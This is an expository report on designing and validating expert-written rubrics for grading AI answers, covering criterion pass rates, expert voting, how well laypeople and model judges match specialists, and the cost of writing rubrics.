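Mixing a few old replies into the new batch tests whether each grader gives the same verdict twice. *RubricCraft* includes this kind of check, which it calls stability. If a grader now reads a criterion differently than in the first round, the earlier verdicts need rechecking. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* admitted to giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades. Grading this way makes the verdicts look more stable than the grader's actual view.

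Perfect agreement is the wrong target for pilot rounds. Borgohain and Mariathas report that in HealthBench, differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only about 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the criteria probably would not have removed most of the disagreements. The rounds can reasonably stop when graders disagree in a fresh batch only over replies that the specialist also finds hard to judge.

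### What pass rates can and cannot show

A criterion's pass rate shows how well it separates the sample answers. If five of ten answers meet the criterion, it distinguishes 25 of the 45 pairs, because each of the five that pass differs from each of the five that fail. If nine meet it, it distinguishes only nine pairs, and if all ten meet it, it distinguishes none. The pass rate does not show whether the passing answers are better or whether the criterion is correct.

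When every answer meets a criterion, the answers may all be good, or the criterion may be too easy. Shaik and colleagues replaced "States the board's structure can limit the CEO's power" because superficial answers met it as readily as substantial ones. The new version requires the answer to name the board's members and explain how they can balance the CEO's influence. They also removed a criterion requiring the answer to state that the board had three members, a fact already given in the question.

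Criteria that prohibit an error can also have high pass rates because an answer can pass by omitting the relevant content. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, has 140 such criteria, including one that prohibits using amounts in pounds instead of dollars. An answer that never mentions the amounts passes. The benchmark also counts a conditional criterion as met if its condition never arises. To stop an empty answer from passing a task, each of the benchmark's rubrics includes at least one criterion that requires the answer to state something. The warfarin rubric avoids the problem by describing faults and giving them negative weights, so an empty reply scores 0.

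When no answer meets a positive criterion, the models may have a real weakness, or the criterion may be wrong or too narrow. One of Shaik and colleagues' criteria required a specific example of a goal for a community programme, raising the share of self-sufficient participants from 18% to 35% over five years. Many other goals would have been just as good, so the revised version accepts any concrete, measurable goal with a timeframe.

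None of the eight replies from models recommended aspirin, so the aspirin criterion made no difference to their scores. It should stay, because the mistake is dangerous and a cheaper or newer model might make it. Tkachenko and colleagues, however, argue that a rubric should leave out basic requirements that any existing model would meet. That makes sense for their purposes of ranking and training models, since such criteria take time to grade and don't help to tell answers apart. But a hospital deciding whether to let patients use a chatbot needs to know that it meets the basic requirements, even if every competitor does too.

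### The strong–weak edge

One way to check whether a criterion favours better answers is to compare the pass rates of two models of known quality. The strong–weak edge of a criterion is

edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

The pharmacist passed four of the stronger model's five replies on the ibuprofen criterion, and one of the weaker model's three. The edge is 4/5 − 1/3, or 0.47, so the criterion seems to favour better replies. The layperson did not pass two of the replies that the pharmacist passed, both from the stronger model, which lowers the edge to 2/5 − 1/3, or 0.07. A low edge can therefore reflect unclear wording in a criterion whose content is sound.

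Tkachenko and colleagues adapted the measure from a filter by Shen and colleagues, who discarded criteria that favoured a weaker model. They also use five strong and three weak answers, have a judge give each verdict three times, and drop a criterion if its edge is below −0.10. With so few answers, a criterion can easily fall below that threshold by chance. If one answer from the stronger model fails a criterion and the other seven answers meet it, the edge is 4/5 − 1, or −0.20, and the criterion is dropped.

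A positive edge can also arise by chance. Suppose a criterion has nothing to do with quality and five of the eight replies meet it. The stronger model will have written at least four of those five 29% of the time, giving an edge of 0.47 or more. Repeating each verdict reduces the judge's inconsistency but doesn't make up for having so few replies.

A negative edge is a good reason to read the answers before deciding what to do with the criterion. The criterion may reward a bad habit, such as referring every question to a doctor, which a weaker model might do more often because it has less to say. Or the stronger model may be worse at something important, in which case the criterion is working as intended. If a criterion has a negative weight, a negative edge is expected, because a stronger model should commit the fault less often. Applying the −0.10 rule to such criteria would remove the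 useful ones.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Tkachenko and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A criterion that separates those two models may not distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

### Whether a model should fail half the criteria

Zhang and colleagues gave a model tips for writing rubrics, including a rule of thumb that a model being graded should fail about 50% of the criteria. They offer no evidence for the figure. Their reasoning is presumably that models are hard to tell apart when they all score 95%.

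Even when models fail half the criteria, a rubric can distinguish their answers only if those answers fail different criteria. If every answer meets the same five of ten criteria, they all tie. The rule also does not account for weights. A reply that misses three of the seven positive criteria in the warfarin rubric can score from 0.30 to 0.80, depending on which three.

Zhang and colleagues' own example shows that a rubric can be useful without following the rule. Two replies correctly diagnosed a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. A model then revised the rubric, partly by adding a criterion on urgent imaging, and the replies scored 25 and 22 out of 27. The better reply failed one of the 12 revised criteria, and the other failed three. The revised rubric kept the basic requirements that both replies met, including the correct diagnosis.

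Some benchmarks apply a similar rule to whole tasks. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), which covers clinical reasoning, keeps a task only if three leading models average less than 0.60 on its rubric. The averages on its five tasks range from 0.09 to 0.57. Selecting for low scores favours hard questions, but it also favours rubrics that are wrong or unreasonably strict, because these lower scores too. In this study, a second clinician checks each rubric for defensible content, suitable weights and missing criteria. Any benchmark that selects tasks this way needs such a check, especially for the lowest-scoring tasks.

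For most rubrics, the half-failure rule is best treated as a reason to examine the criteria more closely. If models meet nearly all of them, the specialist can ask what separates an adequate answer from an excellent one. Adding obscure requirements just to lower the pass rate would not improve the rubric.

### Asking experts which criteria are essential

Neither pass rates nor agreement between graders can show whether a criterion belongs in the rubric. For that, a rubric writer can ask a panel of experts to vote on whether each criterion is essential, and summarise the votes with the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975:

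ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who vote "essential". The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If four of five pharmacists consider the criterion on bleeding signs essential, it gets (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. If only two consider the criterion on the lowest dose of paracetamol essential, it gets −0.2. That criterion can still stay in the rubric with a small weight if it is helpful but optional.

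The same ratio is stronger evidence of agreement when the panel is larger. A ratio of 0.6 takes four "essential" votes from five experts, or 12 from 15. If the experts voted by tossing coins, at least four of five would choose "essential" about 19% of the time, but at least 12 of 15 would do so less than 2% of the time.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the rubric is missing requirements, because the panel votes only on the criteria it is given. An expert may vote for a vague criterion because its subject is essential, even though no layperson could grade it.

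### An experiment with damaged rubrics

Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements like the content validity ratio can reveal what is wrong with a rubric. They took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional work and half for tasks on a computer's command line, and had a model damage them in eight ways:

- replacing precise wording with subjective language
- removing the information needed to check a fact
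- merging criteria
- deleting criteria
- making criteria needlessly strict
- duplicating criteria in different words
- making criteria test the wrong thing
- making criteria easy to satisfy with superficial features, such as keywords or length

For each of the 60 rubrics, they made one version per fault, with about half the criteria affected, which gave 480 damaged variants. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with about a quarter or three-quarters of the criteria faulty, which added 240 variants, for a total of 720.

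They then calculated 17 signals for each rubric, including its average content validity ratio, its number of criteria and how relevant the criteria were to the task. A simple statistical classifier used the changes in these signals to identify the fault correctly in 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged variants. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time when asked directly to name the fault, and guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Most of the classifier's large errors came from confusing similar faults, such as subjective language and missing information.

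The comparison favours the classifier, which was given the differences between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. Claude was given only the task and one rubric. It also had to recognise the 60 undamaged rubrics, which were not part of the classifier's test, and did so 18% of the time. On the damaged rubrics alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%. Someone checking a new rubric has no undamaged original to compare it with, so the classifier's 75.0% doesn't indicate how well it would do in practice. Aich and colleagues say that using it on new rubrics would require norms from a large collection of rubrics.

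Rubric writers can learn more from the individual signals. The average content validity ratio fell sharply when criteria became superficial, needlessly strict or aimed at the wrong thing, but held steady when criteria were missing, duplicated or merged. A high average therefore doesn't rule out gaps, overlap or compound criteria.

Merging criteria also made the rubrics look more relevant. It raised the weighted relevance score by 1.5 standard deviations, and merging more criteria raised it further. Anyone comparing drafts by average relevance should also compare the number of criteria, because the draft with the most bundled criteria may score highest.

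### Weights that run against importance

Aich and colleagues also used the content validity ratio to check whether rubrics give more weight to more essential criteria. They left out 12 of the 60 original rubrics because all the criteria within each had the same ratio, so there was no order of importance to compare with the weights. In the other 48, the weights followed the ratios only loosely, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48, which means those rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria.

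GPT-5.5 simulated the panel of experts for each task by inventing five one-line profiles, such as a cardiologist or a documentation auditor, and voting in each role. Five votes from one model are not independent in the way five specialists' votes are, because the model may make the same mistake in every role. A separate check with three other models confirmed that the average ratio fell for the three kinds of damage that had lowered it most, but this shows only that models agree with one another. Akyürek and colleagues, by contrast, had human specialists review PRBench's criteria.

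The figure of 10 also includes every correlation below zero, however slight, and five votes can produce only six different ratios, so many criteria tie. For these reasons, and because the panel was simulated, the figure is a poor estimate of how often experts misjudge weights.

The weights are worth checking separately, because a review of the criteria's text is unlikely to catch a problem with them. When Aich and colleagues deliberately moved points from essential criteria to less essential ones in 35 of the rubrics, 16 of the 17 signals did not respond. For the warfarin rubric, the pharmacist can compare the five colleagues' votes with the weights. If all five call the 2 g limit on paracetamol essential but only two call the explanation about bleeding essential, the two criteria probably shouldn't both be worth 10 points.

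## How well non-experts and models apply expert criteria

In the invented pilot, a layperson and a pharmacist gave the same verdict 94% of the time. In real studies, researchers have often tested model judges against specialists but have seldom asked laypeople to apply the same criteria, so readers can infer little about one kind of grader from evidence about the other.

Specialists disagree among themselves, so it is fair to expect non-experts and models to agree with specialists only as closely as specialists agree with one another. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that experts' ratings shouldn't be treated as the truth. It measures how closely three experts agree with one another and compares that with how closely models and crowd workers agree with the experts' median rating.

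### Laypeople

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, reports one of the few direct tests of how well non-experts apply expert criteria. Three research assistants who had not gone beyond introductory college biology graded answers to 48 specialised biology questions, using the same scoring guides as three biologists with doctorates. Each guide lists 1 to 22 items, and an answer earns a point for every item it contains.

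The assistants' scores differed from the biologists' average by 18.7% of the scale, or almost two points on a ten-item list. GPT-4.1's scores differed by 12.0%. Without the same figure for a fourth biologist, it is hard to say how much of the assistants' error came from their lack of training. Total scores also hide mistakes that cancel out, such as wrongly passing one item and wrongly failing another.

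The model's lead over the assistants is uncertain. It shrank to 1.5 points, too small to rule out chance, when the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders. The drop suggests some assistants were much more accurate than others. The report also gives conflicting accounts of whether the instructions discouraged the assistants from looking things up. RAND keeps the scoring guides confidential because the biology could be misused, so outsiders can't check whether the items were self-contained.

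In a second pilot, three administrative assistants each graded 47 school essays after a short training exercise. Their error was 15.9% of the scale, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4.1. This is weaker evidence of how well graders apply individual criteria, because the essay rubric uses a single overall grade from 1 to 6.

Research on labeling texts by written rules is more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared specialists, careful non-experts, crowd workers and models on the same texts. Where the models mostly agreed, the specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time, and agreement within and between the careful non-experts and the models was similarly high. Where the models disagreed, agreement fell to 60% among specialists and declined similarly in the other groups. Across three studies, the researchers found no evidence that the careful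 non-experts differed more from the original expert labels than from one another.

Labelling a text is like grading with a self-contained criterion, because in both cases the written rule supplies much of the knowledge needed. But texts chosen for labelling may be easier to understand than a page of legal or medical advice. The result makes it plausible that laypeople can apply good criteria, though RAND's pilot is too small to confirm it.

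The benchmark *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, October 2025) takes the opposite position, and its full title says that its rubrics require professional knowledge "to Answer and Judge". It collected 7,347 verdicts on answers to 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, from graders who had a PhD, an MBA, or a related degree with work experience. Two more people with the same expertise regraded 1,127 of them. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.912. This shows that specialists can apply the criteria consistently, but not that a layperson would fail.

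How well non-experts and models apply expert criteria probably varies by criterion. One finance criterion requires the response to say that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could harm its credit rating. A layperson could look for that statement without knowing whether it is true. A criterion about the mechanism of a chemical reaction is harder for a layperson to check, because the response may describe the mechanism without naming it.

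### Model judges and experts on PRBench

In a test published in November 2025, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three model judges grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 PRBench tasks. The table shows how closely each grader matched the experts. The last row compares the two experts with each other.

| Grader | Average kappa | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
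| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the judges therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. Their kappa was slightly higher and their macro F1 slightly lower, so there is no reason to think they were better graders.

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still make many errors. Suppose two experts give the same verdict on 80 of 100 criteria. On the other 20, a judge must agree with exactly one of them, which adds 10 percentage points to its average agreement with the pair. It can therefore average 80% by matching only 70 of the 80 shared verdicts and contradicting both experts on the other ten. A judge that matched every shared verdict would average 90%, so agreement between experts isn't an upper limit for judges.

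In the validation study, independent experts accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, a higher figure than the experts' kappa of 0.589. Part of the gap arises because 93.9% is a raw percentage, while kappa subtracts chance agreement. A kappa of 0.589 would correspond to raw agreement of about 79% if experts marked half of the criteria as met, or about 83% if they marked 70% as met.

The rest of the gap probably arises because the two groups of experts judged different things. The reviewers judged the criterion itself, which they could do without seeing an answer, while the graders had to decide whether a particular answer met it, which depends on how the answer is worded.

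Two pharmacists might both approve the criterion that the response tells the patient not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it, but disagree about whether a reply meets it. Suppose the reply says, "Most people on warfarin are better off avoiding ibuprofen." One pharmacist passes it because he reads the sentence as an instruction, while the other reads it as a general remark and fails it. They still agree completely about the medicine and about what a good reply should do.

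*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found a similar gap. Human graders wrote their own rubrics for business cases and scored the answers, then reviewed rubrics written by a model. They rated all of the model's rubrics as acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet a judge's scores using those rubrics had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the graders' own. The graders differed in how finely their rubrics divided the task and in the thresholds they set for partial credit. Graders can evidently approve a rubric that leads to scores different from their own.

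### Judges on other benchmarks

HealthBench's figures, from May 2025, resemble PRBench's. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects disagreement among physicians. They suggest reporting a judge's results separately for cases where physicians agree and cases where they disagree, which would help show how many errors are the judge's own.

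In the same analysis, physicians who graded cases in their own specialty did not disagree detectably less than physicians who graded outside it. This gives no support to the idea that applying a criterion requires a specialist in its field, such as a cardiologist for a criterion about the heart. The test was weak, however, because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

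PaperBench (April 2025) tested model graders on five partial attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. Starace and colleagues graded each attempt by hand and treated those grades as correct. Random guessing had an F1 of 0.49, GPT-4o 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84. The researchers describe o3-mini as a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, but less accurate than an expert. The improvement from GPT-4o to the two later models suggests that better reasoning helps when the evidence is scattered across a large body of code.

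Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on ProfBench, with a macro F1 of 0.79. The better judges on PRBench scored almost the same (0.80), which put them on a par with the experts there, because those experts often disagreed with each other. ProfBench's experts agreed more often. Their kappa was 0.912, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 96% because they marked roughly half of the criteria as met, and Gemini fell well short of that. It did best in physics (0.87) and worst in chemistry (0.70).

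Wang and colleagues looked at verdicts on which another judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, differed from the experts, and describe three kinds of error:

- Missing an equivalent statement. One criterion requires the response to identify the formation of a compound called an ylide as a substitution reaction. The response made the ylide in two steps, a substitution followed by the removal of a proton. The expert passed it, but the judge failed it because the second step, which produces the ylide, is not a substitution.
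- Treating something implied as if the response had stated it. The criterion required a general formula, and the response only used the formula in a calculation. The judge passed it and the expert did not.
- Failing to combine information from different places. The response named the solvent once, for all the steps, and described the reaction later. The judge failed it for not naming the solvent.

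The first example is arguably the fault of the criterion. The judge was right on a literal reading, and naming the exact step would have avoided the dispute. A clearer criterion could also specify whether using the formula is enough. The third error occurred even though the criterion was clear, because the judge overlooked the relevant sentence.

These errors matter less when researchers average thousands of verdicts. When GPT-OSS-120B judged three models, its overall scores were within 1.3 percentage points of those from human verdicts and gave the same ranking. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to rank models but not to identify exactly which criteria a particular answer failed.

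Two studies from mid-2026 used newer judges. On *LexRubric*, Qwen3.6-27B gave the same verdict as a legal expert 79.4% of the time, averaged over three experts and 50 tasks, with a mean kappa of 0.589. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to cyberattacks, averaged the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. On 60 checkpoints, the averages had a weighted kappa of 0.94 with a security expert's scores. Weighted kappa treats small differences on a graded scale as minor, so this figure isn't comparable with those for yes-or-no verdicts. The study used only one expert, so it doesn't show how closely two experts would have agreed.

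Averaging experts' scores can make a judge look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support, and their kappa with each other was only 0.40 on one quality. Two model judges had kappas of at least 0.63 with the experts' average rating. The paper warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts, because an average is less erratic than either person's ratings and so easier to match.

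Models also agree with people more when the criteria are easier to verify. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people graded the same answers with each of three rubrics. With the most verifiable rubric, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. With the two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. This supports the advice to make criteria objective.

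Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and even the ones in SecRespond are older than the leading models of December 2026, so the figures may well understate what current models can do. A better model should make fewer mistakes like overlooking the solvent, but it still can't agree with both experts when they disagree.

### How a model should apply the criteria

Dev and colleagues also compared five ways of using a model as a grader, on student essays, biology answers, the ordering of DNA online by AI agents, and responses to harmful requests. They measured error as the average distance from experts' scores. The methods were:

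1. Single rubric: the model reads the whole rubric and grades the answer in one call.
2. Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
3. List of items: the model checks each item in the experts' list in a separate call, and the results are added up.
4. Criteria decomposition: a model breaks a general rubric into smaller criteria, and software chooses their weights.
5. Prompt optimisation: software adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

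The paper recommends a single rubric, which reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with its baseline graders. But those baselines also used a single rubric, with weaker models, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model, not of the method. Comparing the methods on the same model is more informative. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with a single rubric and 23.5% with decomposed criteria. On essays, the two were almost equal, at 13.4% and 13.6%.

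This result doesn't show that specialists should avoid writing atomic criteria. In the decomposition method, a model invented the smaller criteria and software set their weights using artificial answers, so either step could have introduced errors. The biology test is closer to the rubrics described here, because experts had written the items. It compared grading all the items in one call with grading each in a separate call:

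| Model | Error, all items in one call | Error, one call per item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Separate calls helped the three weaker models and slightly hurt the two stronger ones. Most of the differences could be due to chance, but the pattern fits Starace and colleagues' view that a more reliable judge has less need to divide up the task. According to *Agreement Without Alignment*, however, Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls tended to improve agreement with people. A benchmark developer can grade a small sample both ways and compare the results with a specialist's verdicts.

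### What checkable criteria miss

All of these figures measure reliability, and a reliable rubric can still reward the wrong answers. Making criteria checkable by non-experts may increase this risk. A specialist reading a reply notices what comes first, what the writer sensibly left out, and whether the advice suits the patient. These judgments are hard to write as criteria that a layperson can check, so rubrics tend to omit them and list mostly facts.

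Medical educators have studied this problem in practical exams, where candidates interview actors playing patients. An examiner can mark a checklist of questions and actions, or give a "global rating" of the whole performance. *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) used both methods to assess 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced ones. The experienced doctors received better global ratings than the other two groups, but worse checklist scores. This is probably because experienced doctors need fewer questions to find out what is wrong, while a checklist gives points for every question asked.

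The finished warfarin rubric has the same weakness. Suppose a pharmacist replies: "Don't take ibuprofen unless your doctor has approved it, because with warfarin it makes bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is fine. Have you noticed any unusual bruising?" This reply scores 0.70, with 50 points for the warning, 10 for the reason and 10 for paracetamol. The question about bruising earns nothing, although it might reveal that the patient is already bleeding and needs help. A long reply that covers every rubric item scores 1. The unimpressive scores of HealthBench's own expert-written answers may have a similar cause.

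Selecting criteria by how well judges agree on them could remove those that require expertise. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes CalibratedRubric, a method that removes criteria on which model judges disagree. On one benchmark, this brought the scores closer to human verdicts. Some of the removed criteria may have been vague, but others may have required expertise that the judges lacked. A consistent judge also isn't necessarily a good one. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

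Later medical research suggests a smaller difference between checklists and global ratings. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) reviewed 45 studies in *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists Versus Global Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment*. Agreement between raters was similar for checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78). Scores from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.76, so in many settings they rank people in much the same order. Ilgen and colleagues still concluded that global ratings may capture subtler aspects of expertise.

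Weights and negative criteria also help rubrics avoid some faults of a simple checklist. The pharmacist could add a criterion for asking about signs of bleeding, or accept that question in place of a general warning. Comparing a short expert reply with a long, thorough one would help show what is missing. The objection remains strong for qualities like emphasis and knowing when to stop.

### Keeping specialists involved

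One remedy is to add a holistic item, an overall rating of the answer alongside the separate criteria. This rating requires a specialist's knowledge, so it works best on a sample of answers. The specialist should rate each answer before seeing its rubric score. If the pharmacist prefers the short reply above but a rambling one scores much higher on the rubric, the pharmacist can work out why and revise the criteria or weights. A model could rate every answer overall. In RAND's essay test, GPT-4o's overall grades differed from the experts' by an average of 11.9% of the scale. A separate comparison with specialists would be needed to show whether a model can do as well on professional advice.

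Specialists can also check a random sample of individual verdicts. If a judge matches the specialist on 80 of 100 verdicts, its true rate of agreement is probably between 72% and 88%. With 400 verdicts and the same rate, the range narrows to 76% to 84%. These ranges should be somewhat wider if many of the verdicts concern the same few answers. Criteria with large weights, such as the warfarin rubric's criterion on aspirin, need extra checks.

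A third option is to send only the difficult verdicts to specialists, but these are hard to predict. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict them from features such as the criterion's wording and the answer's length, and scored 0.58 on a measure where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Disagreement among models is a more promising sign. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the texts that models disagreed on were also difficult for specialists. But those specialists agreed only 60% of the time, so one specialist's verdict won't settle such a case. It is better to ask at least two and record any disagreement.

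This approach misses mistakes that all the judges make. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that models agreed with one another more than they did with people, so specialists also need to see some of the unanimous verdicts.

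## What expert-written criteria cost

Most of the cost of a rubric is specialists' time. A clinician can write a short rubric in under 20 minutes, but each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to finish. Published totals are hard to compare because most include other work, such as inventing the question.

### Published hours

Starace and colleagues report that a PaperBench rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of labour on average. Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours for the 101 tasks in ResearchRubrics, or about 28 hours a task, including writing the questions and the three-person review. Wang and colleagues report that each ProfBench specialist spent 10 to 20 hours on a task, which included thinking up the question, writing the rubric and grading three answers with a brief justification for every verdict.

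Two financial benchmarks also report total hours. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about 1,200 hours for 20 groups of six related tasks, or 60 hours a group, including time spent collecting and anonymising the case files and writing reference answers. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) used a little over 1,100 hours of auditors' time, but a model drafted most of its rubrics from a senior auditor's examples, so the total doesn't measure how long it would take to write them from scratch.

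Medical rubrics can be much quicker to write. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for the notes that an AI tool produces from recordings of appointments. They spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, planned an hour per case, with 30 minutes for writing and 15 for each of two reviewers, though the actual times may have differed.

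The table converts four of these figures into minutes per criterion. For PaperBench, it assumes that "many tens of hours" means 50.

| Source | Hours per rubric | Criteria per rubric | Minutes per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 28 | 26 | 65 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10–20 | 31 | 20–39 |
| Starace and colleagues | 50 (assumed) | 416 | 7 |
| Shah and colleagues | 0.3 | 5 | 3.5 |

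The clinical rubrics were quick to write partly because the cases already existed and the conversations were short, with a median of 419 words. Two criteria were compulsory in every rubric, and clinicians could start from a partly filled rubric. PaperBench's rubrics took a long time to write in total, but not per criterion, perhaps because many of their criteria are variations on the same check.

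These rates are a poor basis for a budget. PRBench's 19,356 criteria would have taken about 20,900 hours at the ResearchRubrics rate and about 1,100 at the clinical rate. Someone planning a benchmark would do better to time a few complete rubrics for their own type of task.

### What experts earn and what a task costs

Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, pays them an average of $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. One listing for psychiatric expertise offers up to $350, while generalists who check AI search results get $50. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint gives top rates of $250 for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet. The $105 average covers many kinds of work, so people who write rubrics may earn more or less.

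At $105 an hour, the 28 hours for a ResearchRubrics task would cost $2,940, or about $114 per criterion. The task would cost $1,400 at the generalist rate and $9,800 at the top psychiatric rate. ResearchRubrics contributors were not specialists in each topic, so the actual cost could have been below $2,940.

All of these figures are what experts earn. A laboratory that hires them through a company like Mercor also pays for the company's recruitment, vetting, management and profit. Neither news report includes the price laboratories pay. If the company added a hypothetical 40%, the $2,940 task would cost the laboratory about $4,100.

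Some benchmarks have cost far less. *LexRubric*, the Chinese legal benchmark, paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question, depending on its difficulty, for a reference answer and a rubric. Three experts worked on each question, and the total for 872 questions was about $154,000, or about $237 for each of the 649 questions in the final benchmark.

*PLawBench* (2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, reports that each question took an average of three hours and cost more than 100 yuan (about $15) in labour. Its experts had passed the same national qualification exam as LexRubric's, yet LexRubric spent at least $132 per question. PLawBench's figure is only a lower bound, so the true gap may be smaller.

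Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. It probably is for an academic group that wants thousands of tasks at $2,940 each, but a few hundred dollars is not much for a question that a developer will use to test every new model.

### When a rubric pays for itself

The alternative to a rubric is to have experts read and grade every answer. Let C be the cost of writing the rubric, e the cost of having an expert grade one answer, and j the cost of having a judge grade it. For n answers, the rubric and judge cost C + jn, and the experts cost en. The two are equal when

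n = C / (e − j)

If an expert needs an hour ($105) to grade each answer and a judge costs $1 per answer, the $2,940 rubric breaks even at 2,940/104 = 28.3 answers, so it is cheaper from the 29th answer onwards. Ten models answering the question three times each would provide enough answers.

The result depends heavily on how long an expert takes. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 51 lawyers as they assessed AI-written legal documents. Grading one document with a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes. The paper valued the lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they came through a data company and $1,000 an hour if they came from a partner law firm. The table uses these values with the same $2,940 rubric and $1 judge.

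| Expert time per answer | Hourly value | Expert cost per answer | Answers needed for the rubric to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $105 | $105 | 29 |
| 4.73 minutes | $1,000 | $79 | 38 |
| 4.73 minutes | $125 | $10 | 333 |

A rubric for short answers therefore has to be cheap or see a lot of use. Suppose the warfarin rubric took four hours of the pharmacist's time at $105 an hour, or $420. If the pharmacist could grade a reply in three minutes ($5.25) and a judge cost one cent, the rubric would be cheaper from the 81st reply. (These times and the judge's cost are invented.)

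Experts should still check some of the judge's work, which adds to the cost of grading each answer. If they grade a tenth of the answers, the first break-even point rises from 29 to 32. The formula also assumes that experts would grade without a rubric. If they need one to grade consistently, the developer has to pay for it either way, and the judge saves money from the first answer.

PaperBench's rubrics probably paid for themselves within a few submissions. In 2025, Starace and colleagues estimated that the automated judge cost $66 per submission. They put expert grading at $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour, although they say elsewhere that it took tens of hours. If a rubric took 50 hours to write at the same rate, it cost $5,000, and the savings on grading would cover that by the fifth submission. Their main experiment ran six models three times on each paper, producing 18 submissions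 per paper. Each submission also cost about $400 in model fees to produce, but that expense is the same whoever does the grading.

Reuse by other researchers spreads the cost further. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) assessed 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, using 41,180 criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench. It also kept HealthBench's judge and grading instructions.

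A public rubric can leak into the data that developers use to train models, which would inflate later scores. Wang and colleagues therefore keep half of ProfBench private, and Akyürek and colleagues keep some PRBench tasks private. This protects the benchmarks, but other researchers can reuse only part of each one.

### Comparing answers instead

Experts can also assess answers without a rubric by choosing the better of two. In JudgmentBench, a comparison took the lawyers a median of 1.92 minutes, about 40% of the time they needed to grade one document. At $125 an hour, each comparison costs $4, so a $2,940 rubric costs as much as 735 comparisons.

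The comparisons also gave better rankings. Yang, Chen and colleagues had a model write excellent, good and intermediate versions of each document. Rankings from the lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from their rubric scores. However, the better versions tended to be longer, and in a follow-up test the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length. Lawyers may favour longer documents, or a thorough legal document may have to be long.

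The study used one set of rubrics, so it doesn't show that rubrics in general rank answers badly. But a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need a rubric. Rubrics are more useful for finding out what a model gets wrong. They also let the developer score a new model without comparing it with the old ones.

### What a judge costs

A judge's cost depends mainly on how much it has to read and which model it is. Starace and colleagues' judge checked each lowest-level criterion separately, reading parts of the submitted code each time. It processed around 50 million tokens per submission, which explains the $66 cost.

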